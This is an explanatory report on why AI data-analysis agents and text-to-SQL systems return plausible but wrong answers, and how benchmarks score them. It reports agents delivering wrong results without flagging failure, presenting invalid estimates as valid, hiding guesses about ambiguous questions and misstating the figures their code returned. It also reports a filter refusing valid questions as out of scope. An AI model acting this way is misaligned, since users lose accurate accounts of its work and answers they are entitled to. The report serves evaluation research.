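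*How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026) measured repair more systematically, with seven models from 2024 and 2025. The models wrote short Python functions, and a benchmark tested each function on inputs with known answers. After a failure, the model received the error message and tried again, up to four times. On 257 basic problems, repair raised the share solved by 16 to 30 percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 63.8% at first, 86.8% after one correction and 93.8% after four.

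The models repaired about 77% of errors involving undefined names and also did well on syntax errors, but they repaired only about 45% of the cases where a program ran normally and returned a wrong result. The models were told that those results were wrong only because the benchmark had the right answers. The shop owner has no such answer, so the assistant would have reported the wrong result without trying again.

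A program can still be wrong after an error message disappears. *Unreliable in Practice?* (2026) counts an error as partially fixed if it disappears but the program still fails its tests. The study examined errors that stop a compiler, which translates code in some languages into a runnable program. Feedback led to a program that passed every test in 12% to 15% of cases for six of the ten types of error, and in 5.3% of cases for undeclared variables. Adding a missing import usually takes one line, whereas fixing an undeclared variable may require the model to work out how the rest of the program uses it.

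A repair can even turn a visible failure into a silent error. Suppose the shop owner uploads the orders as a spreadsheet, and someone has typed one amount as "60 EUR" instead of 60. Python can't average text, so the first program stops with an error. The model then changes the line that converts the amounts into numbers:

```python
amounts = pd.to_numeric(paid["amount"], errors="coerce")
```

The last setting makes pandas treat any amount it can't read as missing, and pandas leaves missing values out of an average. The program now runs, but it averages only 100 and 80 and returns 90 instead of the correct 80. A better repair would remove "EUR" and keep the 60, but both changes make the error disappear, so the error message doesn't indicate which is better.

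When a valid program answers the wrong question, the model gets no error message. *Neurosymbolic Repo-level Code Localization* (2026) describes this problem in programs that models wrote in Datalog, a query language based on logic. Some programs had elements the wrong way round but still passed the checks on syntax and data types. They failed silently or returned nothing, and were hard for models to correct even after several rounds of feedback.

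A model may still check its code when a result is implausible, such as a negative average order value. But an average of 90 looks normal for this shop, so it gives the model no such reason to check.

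## Why can code run without an error and still be wrong?

A database engine checks only the form of a query, such as whether its tables and columns exist. A query can pass these checks and still answer a different question from the one the user asked.

The average of 90 from the shop owner's spreadsheet was a silent error caused by a bad repair. Many silent errors begin earlier, when the model turns an imprecise question into exact instructions.

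### What the question leaves open

Ordinary language leaves out details that code needs. Writing code to answer even the shop owner's short question about the average order value in November requires at least six choices.

| Choice | What the code has to settle |
|---|---|
| Source | Which table to use, if the shop also has an older copy of `orders` |
| Population | Whether pending orders and test orders count |
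| Period | Which year, and whether the date of purchase or of payment decides the month |
| Definition | Whether "value" includes tax and delivery |
| Grouping | Whether to average over orders or over customers |
| Joins | How to match the orders with other tables, such as a separate list of refunds |

If each choice had only two reasonable options, there would be 64 possible programs for the question. All of them would run without an error, though some would return the same number.

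Large organisations have many datasets, so code may use the wrong one. OpenAI's staff have about 70,000, according to *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026). One employee described spending "tons of time" working out how similar tables differ, since some include logged-out users and some don't. A program that counts users in the wrong table can run without an error and still give the wrong number.

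Familiar business terms can be unclear. *How Anthropic enables self-service data analytics with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) gives the example of "active users". Someone has to decide which actions make a user active, how many days to look back and whether fraudulent accounts count. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) gives an example from medicine, where a program might select patients by the date of a visit when the question concerns the date of diagnosis.

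### Wrong averages from the orders table

The correct answer from the `orders` table is 80, the average of the three paid orders (100, 60 and 80). A query without the line `status = 'paid'` also counts the refunded order of 200 and returns 110. The next query leaves out the refund but divides the total by the number of customers:

```sql
SELECT SUM(amount) / COUNT(DISTINCT customer)
FROM orders
WHERE status = 'paid'
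  AND month = '2026-11';
```

Customers A and C spent 240 between them, so the engine returns 120. This is the average spending per customer, but the owner asked for a different figure. The query differs from the correct one only in its first line.

A wrong query can also return the right number. Suppose the model calculates an average for each customer and then averages those averages. Customer A's two orders average 80 and customer C's single order is 80, so the query returns 80, which is also the average of the three orders. A test on November's orders would not reveal the mistake, but the same query would probably be wrong for December.

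Joins, which match rows in one table with rows in another, can also produce wrong results. Suppose the query joins the paid orders to a table of parcels, and the shop sent the order of 100 in two parcels. That order now appears twice, so the query averages 100, 100, 60 and 80 and returns 85 instead of 80. Xu and colleagues list joins that match many rows with many others, misapplied filters and unhandled missing values as common mistakes that "can silently invalidate results".

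All these figures are believable order values. Peng and Zhao (2026) point out in *Self-service data analytics in Slack* that someone who receives one or two numbers in a chat message doesn't see the trend lines and related figures that a dashboard would show. A recipient who rarely looks at that data will probably accept a wrong number.

### An audit of 580 failed runs

In *Fail Loudly*, Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026) measured how often a data-analysis agent fails silently. They ran DS-STAR, an agent that repeatedly checks its own work, on 1,054 tasks from three benchmarks. The tasks included cleaning data, building predictive models and answering questions about financial records.

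DS-STAR scored zero on 580 tasks. In 405 of those runs (69.8%), it delivered a wrong result that looked normal and reported no failure. It delivered nothing on 84 tasks, which a user would notice.

The 69.8% is a share of the failures. Of all 970 results that DS-STAR delivered, 41.8% were silent errors. The audit left out runs that earned partial credit, so it may have missed some silent errors. The agent ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an inexpensive model, and a leading model might have a much lower rate.

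The researchers sorted the silent errors into five categories. The examples in the table apply these categories to the shop.

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Wrong scope or selection | Including the refunded order |
| Wrong transformation | Joining tables so that one order counts twice |
| Wrong calculation | Dividing by customers instead of orders |
| Wrong output | Returning a list of orders instead of an average |
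| Fabricated or unsupported data | Using an amount that appears in no file |

Scope errors affected 17.6% of the delivered results, transformation errors 12.4%, and the other three categories together 11.8%. More than 70% of the silent errors therefore came from selecting the wrong data or combining it wrongly.

In one transformation error, the task was to place two top-five rankings side by side. The agent merged the lists without specifying which rows belonged together. In SQL, the same mistake would look like this:

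```sql
SELECT *
FROM top_by_revenue, top_by_units;
```

The engine pairs every row in one list with every row in the other, producing 25 rows instead of five, because the query lacks a condition that matches first place with first place, second with second, and so on. The engine can't treat the missing condition as an error, because people sometimes want every combination, such as every shirt size in every colour. RADAR, the researchers' own system, rejects such a merge unless the agent confirms that the merge should produce every combination.

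In another case, the agent lost a year of data through an inner join, which keeps only the rows that have a match in both tables. Suppose a shop has sales figures for 2021 to 2025 but no advertising costs for 2023. An inner join by year drops 2023, including its sales. A left join would keep the sales and leave the advertising cost blank.

Anyone who looked at the 25-row table would probably see that it was wrong. A missing year is harder to spot, and if the program then calculates a single average, nothing in the result shows that the year is missing.

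Sometimes the program is right for the question but receives the wrong data. Many online services ignore a filter name they don't recognise and return all the records, with no error message. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) describes a test on nine real services in which researchers changed one filter name in the documentation. Agents without extra protection gave wrong answers 89.8% of the time. In other tests with silent faults, three leading models were wrong about 70% of the time. These figures measure how agents respond to such faults, not how often the faults occur.

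The agents usually gave a number even after a warning about the data. In cases with a warning, a short instruction that allowed the answer "cannot be determined" cut wrong answers from 70.1% to 18.2%.

### Knowledge that the data does not contain

Some choices depend on specialist knowledge. In *Plausible but Wrong*, Rawat and Flek (2026) tested this with CMBAgent, an AI agent for astrophysics. In 14 tasks, the agent had to use CAMB, a program that calculates the properties of radiation left over from the early universe. They compared the agent with and without CAMB's documentation, and also had GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, write the code alone in one attempt. They ran each version ten times per task.

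| Version | Runs with usable output | Average score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 9% | about 0 |
| Agent without documentation | 62% | 0.15 |
| Agent with documentation | 96% | 0.85 |

"Usable" means only that the output file had roughly the right size and range. The score also depends on whether the program used the right settings and produced the right curve.

GPT-4o-mini alone usually failed in obvious ways. The agent without documentation could work on its code for up to 50 rounds, and it produced usable output far more often. Its results were still mostly wrong, because the extra rounds helped it get the code to run but didn't give it the knowledge it lacked. In about 47% of its runs, the settings were largely right but the computed curve was wrong.

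Even with the documentation, the agent scored close to zero on two tasks. In one, most runs left out a setting called `raw_cl=True`, which made the results wrong by a factor of about 100,000. The documentation did not explain which units that task required.

Rawat and Flek also gave the agent four research problems, with five runs each. One was to estimate the mass and concentration of the dark matter around the galaxy NGC 3198 from the galaxy's rotation speeds. This is difficult because a heavy, spread-out cloud of dark matter can fit the speeds about as well as a lighter, more compact one.

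The agent's estimates of the mass ranged from 10 billion to about 8 trillion times the mass of the Sun, compared with a published value of about 930 billion. Three of the five runs also gave concentrations that the researchers consider physically impossible. The agent reported all these results as valid, without a caveat.

Another problem used supernova data that could not determine the Hubble constant, the rate at which the universe is expanding today. The researchers fault the agent for estimating the constant without authorisation, but the prompt in their appendix asks for that estimate. The agent's mistake was to present the estimate as a measurement, when it only reflected the range of values the program allowed, 50 to 90. The midpoint of that range, 70, is close to published values, so such an estimate can look right.

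Unstated assumptions caused similar errors in simulations of materials. In *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (2026), all five runs of a basic agent on a lithium-ion task contained silent errors. Runs with stronger models on a copper task had two visible errors and no silent ones. The results varied most when the agent had to infer technical details missing from the instructions. Execution errors fell significantly when the researchers added a component that turned the unstated logic of the software manuals into explicit instructions.

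Some knowledge is specific to a company, such as which table its finance team trusts. Claude answered no more than 21% of Anthropic's internal test questions correctly without written guidance on the company's data, and more than 95% with it. The guidance also has to stay current. When it wasn't updated as the data changed, accuracy fell from about 95% to 65% in a month.

Giving a model more information does not always prevent these errors. Anthropic let Claude search thousands of earlier queries and confirmed that it read them before answering. Accuracy changed by less than one percentage point, even though the earlier queries contained the answers to about 80% of the questions Claude had got wrong. Claude could not reliably tell which earlier query matched the new question. Anthropic acknowledges that it has no robust solution for wrong answers that look plausible and go unquestioned.

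### Do assistants ask when a question is unclear?

An agent can avoid some silent errors by asking the user what they mean. *Ambig-DS* (Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents do this when building statistical models that make predictions from a dataset.

In one task, the original instruction was to predict `count`, a column in a table about bicycle sharing. The researchers renamed this column `val_1` and added an artificial column, `val_2`, with the same values in a different order. They changed the instruction to "predict value". Neither the table nor the instruction showed which column the user meant.

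The researchers altered 51 tasks in this way and gave them to five agents. The agents built a model for the wrong column in between 39% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) and 63% (GPT-5.4) of the tasks. These rates are unsurprising, since guessing between two plausible columns would be wrong about half the time. The more serious problem is that the agents rarely disclosed the guess. They mentioned the ambiguity in at most 4% of their final answers, even though some had acknowledged it while working.

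In another 61 tasks, the researchers removed the rule for scoring the predictions, so an agent might not know whether to give a probability or a yes or no. Between 16% and 62% of the runs failed silently, depending on the model, with rates of 19% for GPT-5.4 and 46% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In these runs, the agent either aimed at the wrong measure or submitted a trivial answer, such as the same prediction for every case.

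The researchers then let the agents ask one question, which another model answered truthfully. GPT-5.4's rate of choosing the wrong column fell from 63% to 24%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 39% to 4%. Real users may give less helpful answers.

The agents were less reliable at deciding when to ask. When the prompt encouraged questions, they also asked unnecessary ones about clear tasks, often about style. When the prompt discouraged questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro still asked in 94% of the tasks with an unclear column and in none of the clear tasks, but GPT-5.4 never asked about a missing scoring rule.

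The study doesn't show how common such errors are in ordinary use, because the researchers created the ambiguity deliberately. Real tables usually have more informative column names than `val_1`.

In *Beyond Correctness*, Li, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, on 171 database questions with missing details. They kept only questions the model could answer correctly once it had all the details, so failures came mainly from the missing information rather than from difficulty with SQL. Claude answered 22.8% correctly in a single response and 74.3% when it could explore the database and question a simulated user.

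More than half of those correct answers depended partly on unchecked assumptions. In 40.4% of all tasks, Claude returned the right result without asking about at least one detail that only the user could supply. Like the accidental 80 from the `orders` table, these results were right, but the same assumptions could give another user a wrong one.

When the researchers told Claude to list its questions first, it planned 4.1 per task on average but asked only 3.3. It often became confident after a few replies and started writing the query. Telling it to ask ten questions raised accuracy to 88.9%, but about half of those questions were unimportant or had no answer.

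Too many questions would make an assistant tiresome to use. OpenAI's internal data agent asks for clarification but goes ahead if nobody replies. If a question about business growth gives no dates, for example, it may assume the last seven or 30 days. Xu and colleagues write that the agent summarises its assumptions alongside each answer, which lets the user correct them.

### Why repeated runs can agree on the same mistake

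A user who doubts an answer might ask the same question again. This helps when the model made a random slip, because it probably won't repeat it, but helps much less when the model misunderstands the question the same way each time.

*Confident and Wrong* (Mehta, 2026) found this pattern in software repair, a different task from data analysis. Four models each tried to fix 50 bugs in Python projects, with five attempts per bug, and the projects' tests determined whether the fixes worked. GPT-5 submitted a fix in all 250 runs, but only 44% passed the tests. On 19 bugs, all five of its fixes failed.

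If each GPT-5 attempt had an independent 56% chance of failing, all five attempts would fail on only about three of the 50 bugs. The failures were therefore concentrated on particular bugs. That alone doesn't show that the model repeated the same mistake, since some bugs may have been too hard and the model could have failed differently each time.

Mehta compared the wording of the failed fixes. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5's failed fixes for the same bug had an average similarity of 0.27, compared with 0.01 for different bugs. This comparison exaggerates the effect, because any two fixes for the same bug are likely to change the same part of the code.

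In one case, Astropy, a Python library for astronomy, was converting a certain kind of data without telling the user. The correct fix was to remove the conversion, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept it and added a warning that the behaviour would change in future. It submitted a fix in all five runs, and all five failed. GPT-5 misread the task in the same way and also failed five times. Agreement between runs or between the two models would have been a misleading sign that the fix was correct.

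In another test, Mehta fixed the bugs beforehand, so the models only had to recognise that the code needed no changes. All four models still edited the correct code in most of their runs.

The closest evidence from data analysis comes from Li, Gong and colleagues. In one version of their experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote a second, independent query and went back to asking questions if the two disagreed. The number of wrong answers with an unresolved ambiguity fell only from 29 to 26 out of 171. On two other sets of questions, the rate fell by 3.5 and 1.4 percentage points.

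A model can make the same mistake each time it is asked a question, probably because it sees the same wording and the same column names. Random variation can change how it writes a query without changing how it interprets the question. If the model takes "average order value" to mean spending per customer, a shop owner could ask five times and get the same wrong number every time.

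## How often are the answers right, and how far can the scores be trusted?

Researchers measure accuracy with benchmarks, which are sets of questions with known answers. The best systems in 2026 answered about half to nine-tenths of the questions correctly, depending on the benchmark. The scores are less exact than they look because many official answers contain errors and a wrong query can return the right result.

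### How execution accuracy works

Text-to-SQL benchmarks usually report execution accuracy, the share of questions for which the generated query returns the same result as a reference query that a person wrote in advance. The benchmark's software runs both queries on the same database. Comparing their results is fairer than comparing their text, since many different queries can answer one question correctly.

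However, two queries can agree on one database and disagree on another. Zhong, Yu and Klein (2020), in *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites*, give an example with people aged 34 or over, simplified here:

```sql
SELECT name FROM people WHERE age >= 34;   -- reference query
SELECT name FROM people WHERE age > 34;    -- generated query
```

The generated query is wrong because it leaves out anyone who is exactly 34. The benchmark can detect this error only if the table includes someone of that age.

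| People in the table | Reference result | Generated result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (28), Ben (41) | Ben | Ben | correct |
| Ana (34), Ben (41) | Ana, Ben | Ben | wrong |

Zhong, Yu and Klein proposed running each query on several databases, chosen to expose wrong queries that a single database would miss. They took the reference queries from Spider, a benchmark from 2018, and made an average of 94 altered versions of each, for example by changing `>=` to `>` or 34 to 33. On a single database, 5% of the altered queries returned the same results as the originals. With 1,000 databases of random values, fewer than 1% matched on all of them. Even that can't prove that two queries are equivalent, because no general method can decide whether two queries agree on every possible database.

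Many evaluations still use one fixed database. This often misses errors that appear only when the data contains duplicates or missing values (Chen, Miao and colleagues, *ParSEval*, 2026). Execution accuracy can also be too strict. If a user requests "a list of customers", a query could reasonably return names, customer numbers or both, but most evaluation software accepts only one version (Hassanzadeh, Perlitz and colleagues, *Text-to-SQL Evaluation Toolkit*, 2026). Evaluation programs also differ in how they treat row order, extra columns and empty results, so two execution accuracy figures may not be comparable.

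### What the benchmarks contain

BIRD tests whether a system can turn a question into a single correct query. It has 12,751 question-query pairs for 95 databases, according to the BIRD website, *A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs*. The data comes from real sources and keeps its inconsistent formats. Some questions come with a note of outside knowledge, such as which type of account a customer needs for a loan. Data engineers and database students scored 92.96%.

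Spider 2.0 has 632 tasks based on business databases, which often have more than 1,000 columns. A task can require several queries, often more than 100 lines long, according to the benchmark's website, XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0*. The Spider 2.0-Snow version has 547 tasks that run on Snowflake, a cloud database service.

In KramaBench, the data is in files instead of a database. For each of the 104 tasks, the system gets a large collection of files with irregular layouts, from fields such as archaeology, law and biomedicine. It has to find the relevant files, clean and combine the data, and calculate an answer.

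DABStep comes from the payments company Adyen and the AI company Hugging Face. Its 450 tasks draw on 138,236 card transactions, a table of fee rules and a written manual. *Which Part of the Context Layer Does the Work?* (2026) explains that the hard tasks are difficult because the rules are in the manual, not because the tasks need unusual SQL. An agent that reads only the tables will get a number that looks right but is wrong. The tasks repeat 113 question patterns with different merchants or months, and 12 patterns account for half the tasks, so a system can lose many points by misreading one rule.

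The Data Agent Benchmark tests whether a system can combine databases that don't fit together neatly. Ma, Shankar and colleagues designed it after interviewing six companies that were building such systems, and they describe it in *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (March 2026). One task is to find English-language books in a certain category with a perfect average rating. The books and reviews are in separate databases, which identify the same book as `bid_123` and `bref_123`. Each book's language appears only in a sentence of descriptive text.

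The current version of the benchmark has 104 questions on 17 datasets. *Learned Enterprise Data Comprehension* (2026) describes the earlier version, which had 54 questions on 12 datasets, so scores from the two versions are not comparable.

### Scores in 2026

| Benchmark | Score | Model or system | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIRD | mid-80s | GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, Claude Fable 5 | August 2026 |
| Spider 2.0-Snow | 90.3% | Native mini | May 2026 |
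| KramaBench | 82% | Claude Opus 5.5 | October 2026 |
| KramaBench | 81% | GPT-6 Astra | October 2026 |
| DABStep, hard tasks | 50.8% | DataAgent | September 2026 |
| Data Agent Benchmark | 57% | GPT-5.5 | about August 2026 |

Scores on BIRD have risen steadily. GPT-4 scored 54.9% in July 2023. In June 2026 Google's Gemini-SQL2 reached 80.0%, ahead of GPT-5.5 at about 72.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 at about 70.9%, according to The Decoder's *Google Research's Gemini-SQL2 tops text-to-SQL benchmarks by a wide margin*. The mid-80s figure comes from *Putting Task Expertise into RL* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026). The paper also reports that a model trained on expert-checked examples exceeded human-level accuracy at a fraction of the cost of the leading models.

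KramaBench scores rose faster. In February 2026, *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* reported 44.8% for an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.5. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had reached 82%, according to *Same Context, Different Agents* (Sourati, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Human experts scored 76.8%. The benchmark has only 104 tasks, so a gap of five percentage points is about five tasks, and the best models are probably level with the experts rather than clearly ahead.

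The same models did less well when Sourati and colleagues tested them on four other sets of tasks, which included noisy business tables and questions that combined a database with web pages. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored between 59% and 72% on these.

A score also depends on the harness. GPT-5.5 scored only 22% on KramaBench in the October study, yet it was the best of three models on the Data Agent Benchmark. In the October study, it answered without looking at the data on 54% of tasks across all the benchmarks. When the researchers split the work between a planner, several specialist agents and a verifier, GPT-5.5's average score rose from 21.4% to 58.1%. The same change lowered the average score of the three strongest models by five percentage points.

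The harness made a large difference on DABStep too. Using the same inexpensive model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Yan and colleagues scored 22.8% on the hard tasks with DS-STAR and 47.1% with their own system, RADAR. The 50.8% in the table comes from *Data Agents* (2026), which also reports 94.4% on the easy tasks. The best agent in the original DABStep paper scored 76.4% on the easy tasks and 14.6% on the hard ones.

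On the Data Agent Benchmark, GPT-5.5 scored 57%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 52%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 48%. All three are older than the models that lead on KramaBench. The scoring software accepts any response that contains the complete right answer, even if it also contains wrong information. Ma and colleagues chose this rule because detecting extra errors would require a person or another model. The rule makes the scores somewhat generous, since a user given both a right and a wrong figure may not know which to believe.

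The two studies disagree about the main cause of the remaining errors. Sourati and colleagues found that when agents had looked at the data but still failed, the most common mistake was selecting the wrong part of it, and arithmetic errors were rare. Ma and colleagues attributed only 11% of wrong answers to the choice of data and about 90% to a wrong plan or faulty code. In one case, a program that searched medical text for "MALE" also matched "FEMALE". The studies used different tasks and may have classified errors differently, since averaging the wrong rows could count as either a bad plan or a bad choice of data. Ma and colleagues also relied on GPT-5 to sort the errors, and a human reviewer fully agreed with it in only 20 of 30 cases.

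Some systems may also have had access to the answers. XLANG Lab published the expected answers to Spider 2.0 in December 2024 so that developers could test their own systems. Researchers recovered the answers to 59 hard DABStep tasks from public sources. A system can score well but be less accurate on new questions if its model saw such answers in training or its developers adjusted it to match them.

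### Errors in the reference answers

In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) audited two of these benchmarks. An AI agent built on OpenAI's o3 tested each reference query with smaller queries and wrote a report. Two of the researchers independently reviewed every example the agent flagged, and the whole team settled disagreements. They rejected 46 of the agent's 274 flags on BIRD. They then looked for the same mistakes in other examples and added errors from an earlier audit.

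Jin, Choi and colleagues found errors in 263 of 498 examples (52.8%) in BIRD Mini-Dev, a selection of BIRD's public questions, and in 76 of the 121 Spider 2.0-Snow examples with public reference queries (62.8%). A shorter version of their audit gives 66.1% for Spider 2.0-Snow. Spider 2.0-Snow's makers updated the reference queries in October 2025, after the researchers had copied them, so the current error rate may be lower.

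The researchers sorted the errors into four types. An example can have more than one.

| Type of error | Example | BIRD Mini-Dev | Spider 2.0-Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| The query does not match the question | Latitude and longitude the wrong way round | 77 | 37 |
| The query does not fit the data | School districts included among schools | 152 | 44 |
| The specialist knowledge is wrong | Kindergarten included in grades 1 to 12 | 28 | 9 |
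| The question is ambiguous | "Doctor's diagnosis", when two tables contain a diagnosis | 78 | 18 |

The first example is a Spider 2.0-Snow question about the weather within 5 km of latitude 26.75 and longitude 51.5, a point in the Persian Gulf. Snowflake's function for creating a point takes the longitude first, but the reference query gives the latitude first, so it searches around a point in north-western Ukraine. A system that used the correct order would get different data and be marked wrong.

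The kindergarten example comes from a BIRD question about which state special schools have the most pupils in grades 1 to 12. The accompanying note equates these grades with "K-12", an American term that also includes kindergarten. The reference query uses the K-12 column, so it counts kindergarten pupils, whom the question excludes. A system that ignored the note and correctly left them out could be marked wrong.

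To find out how much such errors affect the scores, the researchers took 100 random questions from BIRD's public development set and corrected the 48 that contained errors. They then ran 16 open-source text-to-SQL agents on both versions. CHESS's score rose from 62% to 81%, which moved it from seventh place to a tie for first, and the agent that had been first fell to seventh.

The researchers compared the rankings using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. The ranking on the 100 original questions correlated strongly (0.85) with the ranking on the full development set, so the sample was representative. Its correlation with the ranking on the corrected questions was only 0.32, which could be due to chance.

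CHESS had often been right all along. On 12 questions, correcting only the reference query changed its answer from wrong to correct, and in 11 of these cases its original query matched the corrected one. In five of the 12, the annotators had forgotten to remove duplicates when counting. The same mistake with the shop's `orders` table would look like this:

```sql
-- How many customers had a paid order in November?
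SELECT COUNT(customer)             -- 3, because A counts twice
FROM orders
WHERE status = 'paid' AND month = '2026-11';

SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT customer)    -- 2, the correct answer
FROM orders
WHERE status = 'paid' AND month = '2026-11';
```

If the first query were the reference, a system that answered 2 would be marked wrong and one that answered 3 would be marked right. An agent called SFT CodeS-15B had benefited from making the same counting mistake as the annotators on two questions, and its score fell from 56% to 52% after the corrections.

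A low score may reflect errors in the benchmark's reference answers, and a high score may come from repeating those errors. Seven of the Spider 2.0-Snow questions can be solved only if the system removes quotation marks from its output, which the questions don't mention. A system that gets these right has probably learned the benchmark's conventions, which are of no use to a company with its own data.

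Some of CHESS's improvement in the re-test came from clearer questions, because it gained another 14 questions where the researchers had corrected the question or its note as well as the reference query. Each question is worth a full percentage point, so small differences in rank could be due to chance. The agents tested are older than the leading models of late 2026, and the audit doesn't show what those models would score on corrected questions.

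Alrashed, Sukoon and colleagues audited Spider, BIRD and a third benchmark, and traced more than two-thirds of the apparent failures to flawed reference answers (*Developing and Benchmarking Verification Algorithms to Improve Text-to-SQL Generation*, 2026). After BIRD's team corrected errors in its development set in 2023, GPT-4's score rose from 46.35% to 49.15%.

Wrong reference queries also make the human score on BIRD hard to interpret. The score, 92.96%, measures how often people's queries gave the same results as the reference queries, so it may differ from how often people were right.

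### What answer matching leaves out

Automatic scoring works best when a question has one fixed answer, so Ma and colleagues left out questions that depend on live outside services and open-ended questions such as "why are my sales going down?". Managers often need answers to open-ended questions, and a good answer includes more than a correct number.

In *Evaluating Enterprise Analytics Agents*, Kolli, Chen and colleagues (2026) at the online marketplace Thumbtack propose a broader method with four review dimensions. The last column shows how these apply to the shop.

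| Dimension | What the reviewer checks | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Question interpretation | The measure, period, customer group and purpose | Calculating spending per customer instead of per order |
| SQL and data sourcing | The tables, joins, filters and calculations | Using an old copy of `orders` |
| Insight reasoning | The interpretation of the results and any claims about causes | Crediting an advert for higher sales without evidence |
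| Output quality | Whether the answer is complete, readable, useful and suitably qualified | Not mentioning that the average leaves out pending orders |

For each test question, an expert in that part of the business writes a reference answer, and a second analyst reviews it. The reference answer includes the expected number and can also list which tables the assistant must or must not use, which steps it should take and which claims it must not make. The assistant then answers each question several times in separate sessions, while software records every query, result and error.

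The researchers tried this on an internal assistant at a large online marketplace, with 50 questions, two unnamed model configurations and three runs each. The faster configuration gave up early in 73% of its runs, while the stronger one never did. The stronger one based its answer on real data in 73% of its runs, compared with 21% for the faster one.

Only the ten finance questions had complete model answers. The stronger configuration gave an answer that looked complete and plausible in all 30 of its runs on these questions. But in 15 runs it used a table other than the company's official source, and in 27 it skipped the expected breakdown of the figures.

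One of these questions asked how first-quarter revenue compared with the year before. The assistant's revenue figures were within about 0.3% of the expected ones, although they came from the wrong table. It also failed to split revenue into the number of projects and the revenue per project. The answer was close enough for someone who wanted only the total, but a manager deciding how to respond to a change in revenue would need to know whether customers were booking fewer projects or spending less on each one.

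Across repeated runs, the stronger configuration also changed its tables or its interpretation on 41 of the 50 questions, and it was stable on only one. A change of table doesn't always make the answer wrong, since two tables can contain the same data. But two managers who asked the same question could get different figures, each with a convincing explanation.

This is a small test at one company, and the researchers did not measure how closely the human reviewers agreed. The method also takes more work than answer matching, because experts have to write detailed model answers for each part of the business.

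Counting completed steps takes less work, and some benchmarks award points for them, but the results can mislead. When Sourati and colleagues divided the work among several agents, the three strongest models gave fewer correct answers, even though their average score for completing the expected steps rose by 11 percentage points.

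## Does the written answer say what the code returned?

Execution accuracy does not cover the text the model writes afterwards, which is usually what the user reads. That text can contain a wrong figure even when the query was right, or describe a calculation that never took place.

### How the model writes the answer

After the code runs, the model generates text a second time to write the answer, with the code's output in its context. It has to choose which values to report, round them, attach the right units and dates, and describe any differences between them. No interpreter checks this step, so a mistake produces no error message.

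Some assistants write the answer by making a separate request to the model, which contains the question, the result and an instruction to summarise. To save tokens, the harness may pass on only the beginning of a long result. Suppose the shop owner asks which customers returned something in November, and the query correctly finds 14. If the model receives only the first ten rows, it may name those ten customers correctly but write, "Ten customers returned something in November."

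The table shows four ways in which the written answer can go wrong.

| Failure | What the interpreter returned | What the user reads |
|---|---|---|
| Copying a result wrongly | 80 | "The average was 88." |
| Passing on a faulty result | 110, because the query counted a refund | "The average was 110." |
| Inventing a result | Nothing, because no code ran | "I ran a query, and the average was 80." |
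| Turning an error into a story | "Connection to payment service failed" | "Customers had trouble paying in November." |

### Miscopied numbers

Rao, Swarnakar and Syed (2026), in *An Iterative LangGraph Agent for Text-to-SQL*, built two assistants that answer questions about 8.6 million crime records from Chicago. Both used the open model GPT-OSS-120B. The simple assistant wrote a query, ran it and summarised the result. The fuller one also rejected questions that seemed off-topic and tested each query before running it, making up to three attempts. The researchers ran each assistant on 96 questions five times with each of four prompts, which gave 3,840 responses.

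With the three more detailed prompts, the simple assistant's queries returned the right result for 92.2% of the questions and the fuller assistant's for 86.8%, counting results that another model judged equivalent to the reference. The fuller assistant scored lower because its filter rejected eight valid questions in every run. One of them asked which year had the highest number of homicides, and the filter's list of accepted phrases did not include "highest". The assistant told the user that the question was out of scope, although the database contained the answer.

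The model did much worse at reporting the results. For some questions, the query returned a single whole number of at least 1,000, so the model had only one figure to copy. Only 399 of the 849 answers to these questions (47%) repeated the number exactly. In one case, the query returned 2,158,897 arrests, but the answer gave 2,158,806.

The 47% is an average of two very different periods. The researchers did the runs one after another, and the copying suddenly improved near the end.

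| Runs, in order | Exact copies |
|---|---|
| Simple assistant, all 20 runs | 82 of 406 (20%) |
| Fuller assistant, first 7 runs | 28 of 154 (18%) |
| Fuller assistant, last 13 runs | 289 of 289 (100%) |

The change came between the second and third of five runs. The assistant, the prompt and the researchers' code stayed the same, so none of them explains it. The researchers suspect that the company hosting the model changed how it ran the model, but they could not confirm this.

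GPT-OSS-120B can evidently copy numbers reliably, and an error rate of 80% is probably not typical of it or of other current models. The result is still worrying for a company that uses a model hosted by someone else, because the assistant's figures could become unreliable without any change to the company's own software. A test that compares only query results would not detect the problem.

An error of 91 in more than two million arrests hardly matters. A similar error in an account number would make it useless, and a wrong first digit could change a decision. Rao and colleagues don't report how large the errors usually were.

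The copying errors also distorted the study's ratings of the written answers. A second model, Claude Haiku 5.5, rated each answer from 1 to 5 by comparing it with the query's result. With one prompt, the fuller assistant averaged 2.75 in its first two runs and 4.03 in the other three. Someone who saw only the overall averages might have concluded that the fuller assistant's extra checks improved its writing.

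In both assistants, the model that wrote the summary received only the first ten rows of the result, while the longest reference result had 77. The researchers did not count the mistakes this caused. The model that graded the answers received at most 20 rows, so it could have missed some of these mistakes.

### False results that models pass on

Exact copying helps only when the result is right. A model could sometimes detect a faulty result by comparing it with its own estimate.

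In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this by falsifying the interpreter's output. They gave 14 models a code tool and 300 arithmetic problems, 50 each on addition, multiplication, division, remainders, logarithms and powers. Whenever a model's program ran successfully, the researchers' software changed every number in the output before the model received it.

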